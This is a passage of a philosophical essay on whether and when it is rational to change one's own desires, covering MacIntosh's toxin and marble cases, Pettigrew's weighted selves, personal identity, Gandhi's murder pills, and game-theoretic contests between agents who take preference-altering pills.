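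*Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh, 2001) explains how foreseen desires can matter even if only present desires give reasons. A person may now want her future desires to be satisfied. She may also need to satisfy a later desire in order to do something she wants now. For example, a writer who isn't hungry may buy food so that she can work through the afternoon. Or the later desire may affect whether her present plans can succeed. MacIntosh's example is someone who most wants a demanding career but foresees a strong desire for children that would probably ruin it. That person should train for a less demanding career now, to avoid ending up in temporary jobs.

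The man with the marbles should plan around his later hatred in the same way. If he expects to throw the marbles away as soon as the owner stops watching, the deal is worth much less than five marbles, even by his present desires.

A case in *From the Perspective of Prudence* (Heathwood 2024) is harder for MacIntosh, although Heathwood devised it to make a point about well-being. Steven is severely depressed, and either of two drugs would cure him permanently. Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and Drug W would also make him prefer warm weather. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, which is cold. Because of his depression, he doesn't care what weather he lives in, or even whether he will later have the weather he would then like.

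Steven should obviously take Drug C. But none of his present desires favours it, so on the standard theory it would be just as rational for him to take Drug W and spend the rest of his life longing for warmth. This suggests that later desires count even when the agent doesn't yet care about them.

MacIntosh briefly considers a weaker kind of prudence that would fit this case, in which a person serves her later desires only where this doesn't conflict with her present ones. It would require Steven to take Drug C, but would still allow the man to accept the harsher marble deal, because his present desire favours it. MacIntosh doesn't adopt it. He says that any requirement added to means-end rationality must derive from the idea of taking effective means to one's ends, and Steven has no end that Drug C serves better. MacIntosh can therefore say that Steven would make no mistake about means and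 ends by taking Drug W. If the choice would still be foolish, then choosing well requires more than taking effective means to one's ends.

### Weighing one's selves against each other

Richard Pettigrew spent more than a decade unsure whether to adopt a child, partly because becoming a parent might change what he valued. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes treating a person as a group whose members are that person's selves at different times. The present self makes the decision on behalf of the group, using a weighted average of all the members' values. The value of an act a is

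V(a) = Σ P(s) × [w₁U₁(s) + w₂U₂(s) + … + wₙUₙ(s)].

Here s is a possible outcome of the person doing a, and P(s) is how likely she now thinks it is. U₁(s) is how much her first self values s, and w₁ is that self's weight. The sum covers all possible outcomes, and the weights add up to 1. If the present self has all the weight, the formula is the same as the standard theory's.

MacIntosh's objection about conflicting rankings doesn't apply to averaging, which produces a single ranking. His argument about the dead doesn't apply either, because each self can value what happens at any time. For example, a woman's present wish to provide for her children still counts, even though she will be dead and have no desires when they inherit.

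Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She currently values directing her own work somewhat more than conformity, which suits conservation better. But she knows that police training tends to make people value conformity. Suppose that conservation work is worth 6 to her past, present and future selves. Police work is worth 2 to her past and present selves, but 18 to the self she would become. If w is the weight of her future self, she should join the police when

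2(1 − w) + 18w > 6,

which is when w is more than ¼.

If each of the three selves has a weight of one third, police work scores highest, at about 7.3. Pettigrew thinks that equal weights can lead to terrible choices. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either make it less oppressive, which all her selves would value at 6, or learn to love it as it is. Her past and present selves value the unchanged society at 2, but her converted self would value it at 18. With equal weights, she should learn to love the oppression, because the sums are the same as in Aneri's case.

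Pettigrew notes that giving no weight to selves with monstrous values wouldn't help with milder cases, where the person has merely sold out. He therefore rejects any requirement to weigh all selves equally, and suggests that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves with closer ties to the present one. These ties may include sacrifices by a past self that benefit the present one, shared memories and beliefs, or similar values on the matter in question. But he finds few strict rules for setting the weights, so two people in Aneri's position could rationally choose different careers.

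Using the values in the marble table, and counting only his present self and one later self, the man should accept the harsher deal if he gives the later self a weight of less than one half. Pettigrew's suggestion about similar values would keep that weight low, because the later self's attitude to marbles is the opposite of his own, so the result could be the same as MacIntosh's. Steven's present self has no preference about the weather, so he should take Drug C if he gives his future self any weight at all. Pettigrew's approach can therefore explain why later desires count for a great deal in Steven's decision and much less in the decision about marbles.

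But the weights need a basis, and Strohmaier and Messerli worry that considerations like selling out are broadly moral and don't belong in a theory of instrumental rationality. They also discuss Edna Ullmann-Margalit's proposal that a person facing such a choice should ask which desires she would prefer to have. This works in some cases, such as that of an addict who wishes he didn't want drugs, but preferences about one's desires can change too, which raises the same problem again.

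The averages also require a common scale for the desires of different selves. Pettigrew thinks desires are easier to compare within one life than between people, because a person has more insight into her own past selves than into other people's minds. This reason is weaker if a pill has replaced most of what she cares about.

Counting past desires, which Pettigrew thinks is at least sometimes permissible, would also make pills less effective as commitments. After the attack, N might give its former hatred of harm enough weight to hold back, and a rival who could foresee this would have less to fear. To deter its rival, N would need a pill that also stopped it from giving weight to what it used to want.

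### Pills taken for one's own good

The man with the vial would take a pill to get a million dollars. Someone could also take a pill to get more satisfaction out of life as it is. Dale Dorsey imagines Faith, a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last remaining tests and become one, or take a pill that will make her prefer being a pilot on Earth. After taking the pill, she would want to be a pilot as much as she now wants to be an astronaut.

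In a 2006 essay, Richard Arneson imagines a more drastic pill for someone who has a spouse and close friends and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would replace these attachments with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These new desires are easy to satisfy, and the pill is guaranteed to increase the total satisfaction in the person's life.

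Under MacIntosh's test, both of them should refuse, because neither pill helps bring about what they want now. The exception would be someone who most wants to be satisfied, no matter what satisfies her.

These pills are a problem for theories that equate well-being with satisfied desire, which say that a person's life goes better the more satisfied desires she has and the stronger they are. If Faith's desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5, satisfying it adds 5 to her well-being. The pill would give her a desire of strength 5 to be a pilot, and since she is already a pilot, that would add 5 too. Satisfying her original desire and replacing it with one that is already satisfied therefore seem to benefit her equally. Arneson's pill is a bigger problem for these theories, because they imply that taking it would make the person better off.

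If well-being consists only in satisfied desire, going into space can't be better for Faith just because it is a greater achievement than staying a pilot. Dorsey also thinks Faith should become an astronaut even if the two careers are equally good in themselves.

Dorsey's own solution, in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018), is to deny that the strength of a self-interested reason depends on how well off the act would leave the person. At any time, the things that would be good for her form a list, ranked by how much she wants them, and her reasons of self-interest are reasons to get things on that list. The pill gets Faith nothing on her list and only changes what is on it. Dorsey calls taking it "aprudent", meaning that self-interest counts neither for nor against it, but he considers failing to become an astronaut imprudent. In later work he adds that an act can't be justified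 by a desire that exists only because of that act.

This means that a person never has a self-interested reason to change what is on her list, which is hard to believe. *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) describes a man who badly wants to be taller but can't grow. He would be much better off if he could come to like his height. Steven's case raises the same difficulty, since cold weather will be on his list only if he takes Drug C.

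Dorsey considers a similar objection about someone who could swap an unachievable whim for a desire that is easy to satisfy. One of his answers is that a passing whim may not express the person's values, so satisfying it may not matter to her well-being. He also suggests that total well-being might provide weak reasons after all, strong enough to justify getting rid of a whim. The second answer would let Steven choose Drug C. It would also give the short man some reason to change, but a weak reason doesn't seem enough if he cares deeply about being tall.

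Heathwood accepts that changing one's desires can be just as good for a person as changing the world. He suspects that people who want Faith to refuse the pill are reacting to other features of the story, such as the mind-altering drug, how long she has wanted to be an astronaut, and the glamour of space. He leaves these features out of another case, in which Riesen must paint his new house white or grey. Riesen prefers white now but would come to prefer grey if he thought a little longer, and he will be happy with whichever he chooses. On Dorsey's view, Riesen should apparently choose white now, because he would want grey only as a result of thinking longer. Heathwood finds this implausible and thinks it doesn't matter which Riesen does.

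Heathwood is right about Riesen, but Riesen has built almost none of his life around his preference. The example shows that people need not protect every desire they have, though they may still have reason to protect an ambition around which they have built their lives. Faith's long attachment to becoming an astronaut may be part of what matters in her case.

Yu tries to explain the attachment without giving up the idea that well-being is satisfied desire. Faith probably has other desires that Dorsey's story leaves out. She may want to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, to avoid changing her mind by artificial means, or to live a meaningful life. If her only such desire is to keep her ambition, and it has a strength of 3, then becoming an astronaut scores 5 + 3 = 8. Taking the pill scores 5 − 3 = 2, because it satisfies her new desire but frustrates her desire to keep her ambition.

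The pill might also give her a desire of strength 3 to have lost her old ambition. The pill's score would rise to 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is still less than 8. If that desire had strength 6, the scores would be equal, and Yu concludes that self-interest would favor neither choice. He is willing to accept this, and suggests that Faith might still have other reasons to refuse the pill, such as self-respect.

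Yu's explanation is plausible for Faith, but it doesn't cover Arneson's pill, which increases lifetime satisfaction even after all losses are counted. To deny that this pill is good for the person who takes it, one has to hold that the desires it creates don't count as much as the ones it destroys. Heathwood notes that a theory described by the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick has this implication. On that theory, a person's future good is what she would now want if she could foresee and fully imagine all the consequences of her choices. Faith's good would then be to become an astronaut. But the theory would give Steven no reason to prefer Drug C, unless imagining the winters in Fargo gave him a preference he doesn't now have.

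### Whether the same person survives the change

All of this assumes that the person who takes the pill is the same person who gets the benefits. If people were nothing more than their present desires, nobody could survive a change of desire, and someone who took a pill to get marbles would be getting them for somebody else.

MacIntosh replies that this wouldn't matter for every desire. Someone with a contagious disease could rationally die to save other people, since she wants them to live. N's desire for less harm doesn't require N to survive as the same agent either. But the man with the vial wants a million dollars for himself, so he must still exist when the money arrives.

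In MacIntosh's deliberately extreme test case, Christ is in N's position. To deter an attack, Christ, who loves people, acquires the values of Dr. Strangelove, who loves violence when provoked. MacIntosh thinks that Christ survives even this change. In a second version, nobody is threatening an attack, and someone wipes Christ's brain against his will and reconditions it into Strangelove's. MacIntosh thinks that Christ does not survive this.

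In the first version, unlike the second, Christ's old values give him a reason to acquire the new ones, and he changes because of that reason. MacIntosh compares this with changing one's mind in response to evidence, which nobody regards as a threat to identity, even when the new belief contradicts the old one. On his view, a person is a mind that updates itself rationally, and someone whose desires could never change in this way would be less of a person. He allows that people survive some irrationality, and thinks there is no precise point at which they cease to exist.

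A pill may not count as this kind of change because, as with N's pill, only the decision to swallow it is reasoning. *Transformative Choices* (Chang 2015) distinguishes being transformed by a choice from being transformed by an event that follows it, and gives a brain-scrambling pill as an example of the second. Even if Christ chooses to take his pill, the change is something that happens to him.

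MacIntosh could reply that the reasons still explain the change, since Christ wouldn't have taken the pill without them. But Christ would have ended up with the same brain, memories and values if he had mistaken the pill for an aspirin. If rational change is what preserves a person, he might survive if he took the pill for those reasons but not if he took it by mistake. It is strange for his survival to depend only on why he took the pill, although that difference is a good reason to hold him responsible for the change only in the first case.

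MacIntosh's account of rational action has a related difficulty with desires that a person didn't rationally choose. In 2001 he mostly says that she should act on them once she has them. But in a footnote he wonders whether she should instead act on the last desires she held rationally, and he leaves the question open. On the first view, someone who took Arneson's pill by accident should turn on the television, and on the second she should go back to philosophy.

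Parfit's approach avoids deciding whether the person survives. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) observes that most people believe any future person must be either them or someone else. He came to think that the more important question is often how strongly two selves are connected, for example by shared memories, beliefs and values. This connection can be a matter of degree.

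Parfit's best-known example is a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit vast estates and wants to give them to the peasants. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. In middle age he does ask. Normally someone who has been promised something can release the other person from the promise, but Parfit thinks she should refuse, because in an important sense the man asking is not the man she promised.

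If degrees of connection are what matter, the size of the change a pill makes is very important. MacIntosh says that N should make the smallest change that works, and a Christ who followed this advice wouldn't become much like Strangelove. He would remember everything, and he would love people as before except when dealing with attackers he could have deterred. Arneson's pill would leave the person's memories but remove the love of spouse, friends and work. Someone considering it would have much less reason to count the satisfaction of the contented television viewer he would become as his own gain.

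## Do chosen desires stay put, or do they call for further changes?

The man with the vial has taken the pill, the scanner has detected his intention to drink the toxin, and the million dollars arrived this morning. Suppose he also has a second pill, which would restore his old desires. If he takes it before the afternoon, he can keep the money and not drink the toxin.

He would have liked this plan last night, but it could not have worked, because planning to take the second pill would have kept him from intending to drink. Knowing that the first pill would wear off by breakfast would have had the same effect. N has the same problem if its rival can foresee that N would take a second pill after an attack. In both cases, the first pill is useful only if the desires it produces give the agent no reason to take the second.

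This depends on what the reward is for. In MacIntosh's 1993 version of the puzzle, the billionaire pays the man if, by tonight, he wants to drink. At midnight the man can want to drink while knowing that he will no longer want to by breakfast, so under those terms he could take both pills and keep the money.

### Why the man would refuse the second pill

If the first pill changed his ranking, he now prefers drinking this toxin to avoiding a day of sickness. The second pill would stop him from drinking, so he has no reason to take it. N has even less reason, because until an attack comes, it still wants as little harm as possible, and its readiness to retaliate still prevents harm.

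One might object that a desire can justify something only while a person has it. The man's old desires gave him a reason to acquire the new one, but they are gone and can't give him a reason to keep it. MacIntosh replied in 2001 that the new desire itself provides this reason, because keeping it makes the man more likely to drink. The desire continues to provide a reason to keep it until replacing it becomes a better way to satisfy it. If keeping or dropping a desire would make no difference to whether it is satisfied, the person may do either. For example, someone who loved collecting peaches is free to take up philosophy once peaches are extinct.

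This makes most desires stable, including foolish ones. A man who came to love gravel by accident would have the same kind of reason to keep loving it.

A small payment may still be enough to overcome the desire to drink in the man with the vial. MacIntosh advises making the smallest change that works, which would leave the man only slightly preferring drinking to avoiding sickness. Suppose he would pay \$10,000 to avoid a day of sickness, and the pill makes drinking worth \$11,000 to him. Any offer above \$1,000 would then persuade him to take the second pill. If he foresaw such an offer last night, he could not have intended to drink. The smallest change that works must therefore be large enough to outweigh the offers he expects.

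A desire can also fade by itself. MacIntosh says that a person should reinforce a desire she would otherwise lose, provided that keeping it would help to satisfy it. He considers needing such reinforcement a failure of rationality. But someone who relies on pills may well need it, and N's new desires would give N a reason to take another dose.

### The marble hater meets someone else

In the harsher marble deal, a man who wanted as many marbles as possible came to hate them, and the owner forced five on him. MacIntosh imagines that the man then meets someone who will force more marbles on him, say, ten, unless he comes to want this to happen. He can keep hating marbles and have 15, or change and have five. Since he hates marbles, five is better, so he should change again.

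MacIntosh concludes that the hatred of marbles becomes irrational only at this second meeting. The man was right to acquire it and is now right to give it up. Judged by his original desire, the second change leaves him with ten fewer marbles, but he still has five, more than he would have had if he had never changed. The first change was therefore worth making even if he foresaw the second.

That is not always so. Suppose the second person offers instead to take the five marbles away if the man comes to love marbles again. He hates them, so he accepts, and he ends up where he began, wanting marbles and having none. If he had foreseen this, and cared only about how many marbles he ended up with, he would have had no reason to make the first change.

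MacIntosh's test gives the right answer here as long as the man includes any later changes that he can foresee his new desires leading him to make. He needs to subtract whatever he would lose through those changes before deciding. A later change that he couldn't have foreseen doesn't count against the earlier one.

### A dealer who profits from both desires

A series of changes can leave someone worse off even though each change seems to benefit him. Take a collector with ten stamps and ten coins who wants as many stamps as possible and doesn't care about coins. A dealer offers him one stamp to start caring only about coins, for a fee of two coins. The collector gains a stamp and loses nothing he cares about, so he accepts. The dealer then offers him one coin to go back to caring only about stamps, for a fee of two stamps. He accepts again, and ends up with his original desire but only nine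 stamps and nine coins.

| | Stamps | Coins | What he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | Stamps |
| After the first change | 11 | 8 | Coins |
| After the second change | 9 | 9 | Stamps |

After nine rounds he has one stamp and one coin, and can't pay the next fee.

Each offer gives him more of what he wants at the time he accepts it. But each full round leaves him with fewer stamps and fewer coins, so he is worse off by either desire. One can therefore criticise the series without deciding which desire is better to have.

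The collector can avoid the loss by looking ahead. Suppose he knows the dealer will make at most two offers and will leave for good if he refuses one. Once he loves coins, he will accept the second offer, which will leave him with nine stamps. He now has ten, so he should refuse the first. If there will be three offers, he should accept the first. As a coin lover, he will foresee that accepting the second would lead him to accept the third, which would leave him with seven coins instead of eight. He will therefore refuse the second, and the dealer will leave. The collector will have 11 stamps, which is what he wanted when he started. However many offers he expects, he will change his desires at most once.

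The dealer's scheme resembles the one in a standard argument against cyclic preferences. Suppose someone prefers F to G, G to H, and H to F. If she has G, she will pay a little to exchange it for F, then pay again to exchange F for H, and again to exchange H for G. She has paid three times to get back what she had, and many philosophers take this as a sign that her preferences are irrational.

But the collector never has cyclic preferences. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* describes Cyril, who chooses F over G, later G over H, and later still H over F. One can infer that Cyril has changed his mind rather than that he is inconsistent. The collector has changed his mind too, so his losses show only that he didn't look ahead. At any given time, he can say which outcome he likes best. Someone with cyclic preferences can't, even if she is offered her choice of F, G and H for free.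 MacIntosh says this is why cyclic preferences can't serve as a basis for choice. She might avoid losing money by refusing to trade, but she would still have no best option.

MacIntosh allows that it could be rational to make one's preferences disorderly. Suppose a demon will frustrate a person's desires unless she does this, and if she does, they might be satisfied without any further action from her. Then she should comply. Normally this would be a mistake, because she could no longer choose effectively what to do about the things she had wanted.

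### Gandhi and the one per cent pills

The collector's two desires are completely different, so he can easily tell that he has changed. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a series of much smaller changes. Gandhi would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, because he doesn't want anyone to die. But suppose the pill would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. He would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could perhaps save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

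Gandhi might decide, after careful thought, that five pills is the right number. But after taking five, he has only 95 per cent of his original reluctance to kill, and he minds losing a little more of it less than he would have at the start. If he is always comfortable with becoming 5 per cent more murderous than he already is, he will keep taking pills until he kills everyone he meets.

Some invented figures show how the disagreement arises. Suppose that each pill removes one point of reluctance from an original 100 and earns a million dollars for charity. Suppose also that whichever Gandhi is choosing thinks that losing *d* more points would do as much harm as *d*²/10 million dollars would do good. The net value of taking *d* more pills, in millions, is then

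*d* − *d*²/10.

For the original Gandhi, five pills are worth 2.5, six are worth 2.4, and all 100 are worth −900, so he would choose to stop at five. But once he has taken five, he measures further losses from his new level of 95, and one more pill is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to him. He now sees a clear benefit in the sixth pill, which he originally considered slightly harmful.

Gandhi could avoid the disaster by refusing even the first pill, but Alexander finds this odd too, since Gandhi would give up a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice. He suggests that Gandhi set a limit in advance, either by swearing to take only five pills or by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, which here means an arbitrary point that people come to treat as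 a dividing line.

Such a fence has to rely on something the pills don't change. The oath will hold only if Gandhi still cares about keeping oaths, and the threat to his possessions will work only if he still values them enough. If Gandhi is at 95 and thinks he could set a new limit at 90, he expects to gain 2.5 million by crossing the old limit, so he will cross it unless his possessions are worth more than that to him.

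A limit can sometimes work without a penalty. Alexander describes playing a computer game late in the evening and planning to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth it, and at 12:10 they do again. But he can turn the game off if he sees the choice as one between stopping at midnight and probably playing all night. Gandhi would also stop at 95 if he believed that a sixth pill would lead to all the rest, an outcome worth about −808 by his values at that point. Midnight is a better limit than 12:10 because it is a natural place to stop, and someone who thinks he could stop just as easily at the next limit has little reason to respect this one.

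The slope exists because the pills weaken the desire that would make Gandhi refuse more pills. N can avoid the slope by acquiring only the narrow desire MacIntosh recommends, since N would still resist pills that weaken its hatred of other harm as strongly as before. A pill that made N hate harm slightly less in general would be much more dangerous, even if its immediate effects were smaller.

### Planning for desires one does not have yet

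Economists have studied foreseen changes of preference since 1955, when Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* distinguished three kinds of people who will later want to abandon their plans. The first don't foresee this, so they keep making plans and dropping them. The second bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. The third can't bind themselves, so they choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out. In 1976, Peter Hammond generalized the treatment to any pattern of changing preferences that the person foresees with certainty.

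The third approach is called sophisticated choice. The person starts with the last decision, predicts what she will choose given the desires she will have then, and reasons backwards to the present. The collector reasoned this way about the dealer's offers.

Gandhi can do the same, if a refusal ends the offers and he refuses any pill that would leave him no better off. By the formula above, he would take all the remaining pills if he had nine points or fewer. With exactly ten, he would stop, because taking one more pill would lead him to lose all ten points, for a net gain of zero. With 11 to 19, he would therefore go down to ten and stop, and with 20 he would refuse the next pill. The pattern repeats every ten points up to 100, so the original Gandhi refuses the first pill. He avoids becoming a murderer by looking ahead, but he misses the 2.5 million he could have gained by binding himself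 to stop at 95.

Sophisticated choice treats a person's later desires as facts about what she will do. The usual models represent her future as a branching tree, in which each decision point has its own probabilities and utilities, and these can differ in any way from the earlier ones. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn argues that this approach leaves out something important, because two situations can have exactly the same tree and still call for different decisions.

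In one of his two examples, someone reading a beautiful travel brochure in the evening wants to book a trip for €3,000. He can decide now to go to the agency first thing in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether he still wants to go. In the other, someone is about to walk down a street of hawkers selling ornate goods that he thinks aren't worth even €5. He can decide to ignore the hawkers, or listen and risk being talked into buying something.

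In both cases, the person can protect his present preference or expose it to an even chance of reversal. If acting on his present preference is worth 1 to him and doing the opposite is worth 0, protecting it is worth 1 and exposing it is worth 0.5. His present desires therefore favor protecting it in both cases. But many people would sleep on the trip and ignore the hawkers. Spohn thinks both choices are reasonable, because the person trusts his desires after a night's sleep more than his present ones, and his desires after a sales pitch less. The tree doesn't show which of his future points of view he considers better than his present one.

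Spohn also gives a less convincing pair of examples about beliefs. A patient can take a test that may reveal whether he has a disease, and a traveller who doesn't know whether his train leaves at eight or eleven may forget one of the times overnight. Spohn gives both cases the same probabilities, and thinks the patient should take the test and the traveller should write both times down. But those probabilities imply that if the traveller forgets one time, the one he remembers is always correct, so forgetting would do him no harm and he would have no reason to write anything down.

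A defender of the standard theory could say that the person's present desires differ between the brochure and hawker cases. He wants to book a trip only if he would still like the idea in the morning, but he wants to avoid buying junk even if a hawker could change his mind. Spohn admits that more detailed models could distinguish his examples, but he expects that those models would face new counterexamples. In *Reflective choice* (2025), he proposes a decision rule that takes into account how favourable the person judges each foreseen change to be.

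That assessment would help Gandhi, who regards the man he would be after fifty pills as a worse judge than himself and so has good reason to restrict what that man can do. Before taking the pill, N may also think that its later point of view will be worse than its present one, but it has to leave the decision about what to do after an attack to its later self, because the threat works only if the altered N will be free to carry it out.

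### Changes that soon pass

Unlike the lasting changes made by the pills, some changes in desire last only briefly. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma (2018) describes someone who wants to watch one episode of a television series during a coffee break. Before the break, she prefers watching one episode to watching none, and none to two, because two would keep her from finishing her work. After the first episode, she prefers two to one, and one to none. Her original ranking returns once she has watched the second.

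If she reasons backwards, she will see that watching one episode will lead to two, so she will watch none. Yet at every point she would rather watch one than none. It seems she could do better by resisting the second episode, but when the time comes she doesn't want to.

Gauthier's 1994 test appears to help the viewer keep her resolution. Even when tempted, she thinks stopping after one episode is better than having watched none, and she would have watched none if she had not resolved to stop. Thoma answers that the way of deliberating that is best by the viewer's preferences at that moment lets her watch both. The viewer may want to resist the same temptation tomorrow, but she can consistently prefer a rule that makes an exception for today. An appeal to cooperation between her earlier and later selves also fails, because either the later self never agreed to the arrangement or she is the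 same person and has changed her mind.

Thoma suggests that preferences may not be the right standard, because they may be summaries of a person's underlying desires, and a summary can be wrong. If the viewer wants to finish her work just as much as she did before, her preference for a second episode misrepresents what she wants, and it is rational to resist it. If her underlying desires have changed, means-end rationality does not require her to resist. When a preference soon passes, that is some evidence that it is a misrepresentation, but Thoma notes that a brief preference can also be the more accurate one, as in Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman in labour who asks for an epidural after resolving not to have one.

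A pill that wore off after a day would give the man with the vial the same pattern of preferences as the viewer. On Monday he would dislike the idea of drinking, on Tuesday he would want to drink, and on Wednesday he would dislike the idea again. But the pill changes his underlying desires and doesn't just make him misjudge them, so he can't refuse to drink on Tuesday on the grounds that he doesn't really want to. If the pill only confused him about what he wanted, a moment's clear thought on Tuesday could stop him from drinking, and if he foresaw this on Monday, he could not count on getting the million.

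## What happens when several agents choose their desires against one another?

In each case so far, only one agent has had a pill. N's rival, the billionaire and the marble owner all kept the desires they started with, so the agent with the pill could treat those desires as fixed. If the others have pills too, which desires would benefit an agent depends on which desires the others choose, and the others face the same problem.

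### Wanting to cooperate with whoever wants to cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tanya and Cinque get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Suppose both can take a pill that changes their desires before they inspect each other. The natural desire for Tanya to acquire is to cooperate with Cinque if he wants to cooperate with her. But if he acquires the matching desire, each wants to cooperate only if the other wants to, so nothing settles whether either wants to cooperate. MacIntosh concludes that neither yet does.

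They could avoid the circle by coming to like mutual cooperation best, even better than cheating a cooperator. MacIntosh shows that this doesn't guarantee cooperation if they choose in secret. Suppose Tanya now values mutual cooperation at 40, cheating Cinque at 30, mutual defection at 20 and being cheated at 10. If she thinks he is as likely to cooperate as not, she expects 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 from cooperating and 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 from defecting. She should cooperate if she is slightly more confident in him than that, and defect if she is slightly less. Even if she knows his desires, she can't predict his choice, because he is in the same position. The problem would disappear if one of them chose first and in the open, because the other would want to match a cooperative choice.

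MacIntosh therefore proposes a more complicated ranking. From most to least preferred, Tanya should want:

1. to defect against anyone she knows has defected or probably will, and anyone who always cooperates or always defects;
2. mutual cooperation;
3. to cooperate with people who choose as if items 1 and 2 were their own first two preferences, unless she knows they have defected or probably will;
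4. to cheat such a person;
5. to cooperate and be cheated.

Item 3 refers only to other people's first two preferences, neither of which mentions item 3. Tanya can therefore check whether Cinque qualifies without first working out whether he wants to cooperate with her. If he does, item 1 gives her no reason to defect. Cooperating satisfies her third preference whatever he does, and defecting would satisfy only her fourth, so she cooperates. He reasons the same way, so they also get the mutual cooperation that each ranks second.

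Neither Tanya nor Cinque has to wait for the other to change first. If Cinque keeps his old desires, Tanya will defect against him and get 1, as she would have without the pill. If he has changed too, she gets 2. She will also get 3 by defecting against anyone who always cooperates, whom MacIntosh calls a habitual sucker. Defecting in that case serves her original desires, but it makes her new ranking less admirable than a general wish to cooperate.

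Item 1 is still somewhat circular, because how likely Cinque is to defect depends partly on whether he thinks Tanya will. If each suspects the other, both will defect and both will be right. So the ranking doesn't guarantee that two people who have it will cooperate. But it does lead them to cooperate when neither has any evidence that the other will defect, which the simpler ranking failed to do.

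Tanya and Cinque each need to be able to detect the other's desires, and to know that the other is rational and free to act on them. Neither needs to see what the other chooses. Tanya also has to know how Cinque would treat a defector, because she treats him differently from someone who always cooperates, and either of them would cooperate with her.

Tanya doesn't need the other agent's mind to work like hers. Under MacIntosh's ranking, anyone who chooses as if they had the right preferences is acceptable, even if they are moved by a rule or a brute disposition. But he imagines stricter agents who have changed their dispositions and will cooperate only with others who have done the same, not with people who have changed their preferences. To deal with them, Tanya would have to stop being moved by preferences and become an agent of their kind, if she could. The agents would then have to settle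 on one kind of change, but he thinks they would have no conflict of interest over which.

### Threats and coconuts

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player wants the other to take the pill too, whereas in conflicts involving threats, each would rather be the only one who has taken it.

Parfit imagines two transparent people on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who carries out any threat he makes, and tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer. This will probably work, because the threat-fulfiller can see that his threats would be ignored and so has no reason to make them. But one day, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

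Gauthier's early theory, which judges an act by whether the disposition behind it was worth acquiring, implies that the threat-ignorer should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier accepted this at first, but later required that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life better. Parfit adds to the example that the threat-ignorer would have died long ago without his disposition, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has done him more good than harm, so even the revised theory implies that he should refuse to hand over the coconut, although he would soon be free if he handed it over.

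Suppose both men had taken pills that changed their preferences. One now wants above all to carry out his threats, and the other wants above all never to give in to one. On MacIntosh's theory, each had good reason to take his pill, and each acts rationally in the dispute over a coconut that kills them both.

If the threat-ignorer tried to avoid this by making an exception for threats that would be disastrous to ignore, he would invite exactly those threats, because he is transparent. Parfit notes Gauthier's similar point that any qualification to the disposition might reduce the protection it gives. MacIntosh's advice to make the smallest change that works is harder to follow when an opponent can choose which situations arise.

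The threat-ignorer protects himself even though he changes second, because the other man still decides whether to threaten him. A more dangerous pill would make the first man want to punish anyone who refused him coconuts, even if he had no hope of getting any. The second man would then die if he refused, so he would do better to hand over the coconuts.

### Choosing desires as a game

Suppose two people, A and B, each have a pill that produces this unbending kind of desire, and each must decide whether to take it without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each result is by the desires each person has beforehand, with A's number first.

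| | B keeps the old desires | B takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old desires | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A takes the pill | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps the old desires, A does better by taking the pill, which brings 3 instead of 2. If B takes the pill, A does better by not taking it and giving way, which brings 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither agent could gain by changing only their own choice. In one, only A takes the pill, and in the other, only B does. The payoffs give no reason to favour one over the other.

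There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random. If B takes the pill with probability *q*, A can expect 3(1 − *q*) from taking it and 2(1 − *q*) + *q* = 2 − *q* from not taking it. These are equal when *q* is one half. Each then expects 1.5, and there is a one in four chance that both take the pill and get nothing. The equilibrium can also describe agents who don't randomize, as long as each thinks the other is as likely as not to take the pill.

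They would do better to toss a single coin to decide who takes the pill. Each could then expect 2, with no risk of disaster, and the loser would have no reason to cheat after seeing the winner take it. But they would have to agree on this before either acted.

Making the disaster worse makes it rarer in this equilibrium. If each gets −8 when both take the pill, each takes it one time in ten, the chance of disaster falls to 1 in 100, and each has an expected payoff of 1.9. This depends on both judging the odds correctly, and mistakes now do much more harm.

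Whether the old desires pass MacIntosh's self-maximising test therefore depends on what the other person has done. If only one person has a pill, that person should take it, and gains 1. If both have pills and each reasons as if they were the only one, both get 0, and they would have been better off without the pills. So an argument that convinces a single agent to change its desires may be bad advice for everyone who could follow it. MacIntosh's ranking for the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have this problem, because it is at least as good as the old one whether or not the other player adopts it.

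It also matters who moves first. If A can take the pill and let B see this before B decides, B will give way, and A will get 3. So both have a reason to hurry, and if both take the pill before seeing what the other has done, both get 0. Being bad at detecting desires can protect B, because A gains nothing by taking a pill that can't affect what B does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same weakness would harm B, who couldn't tell whom to cooperate with.

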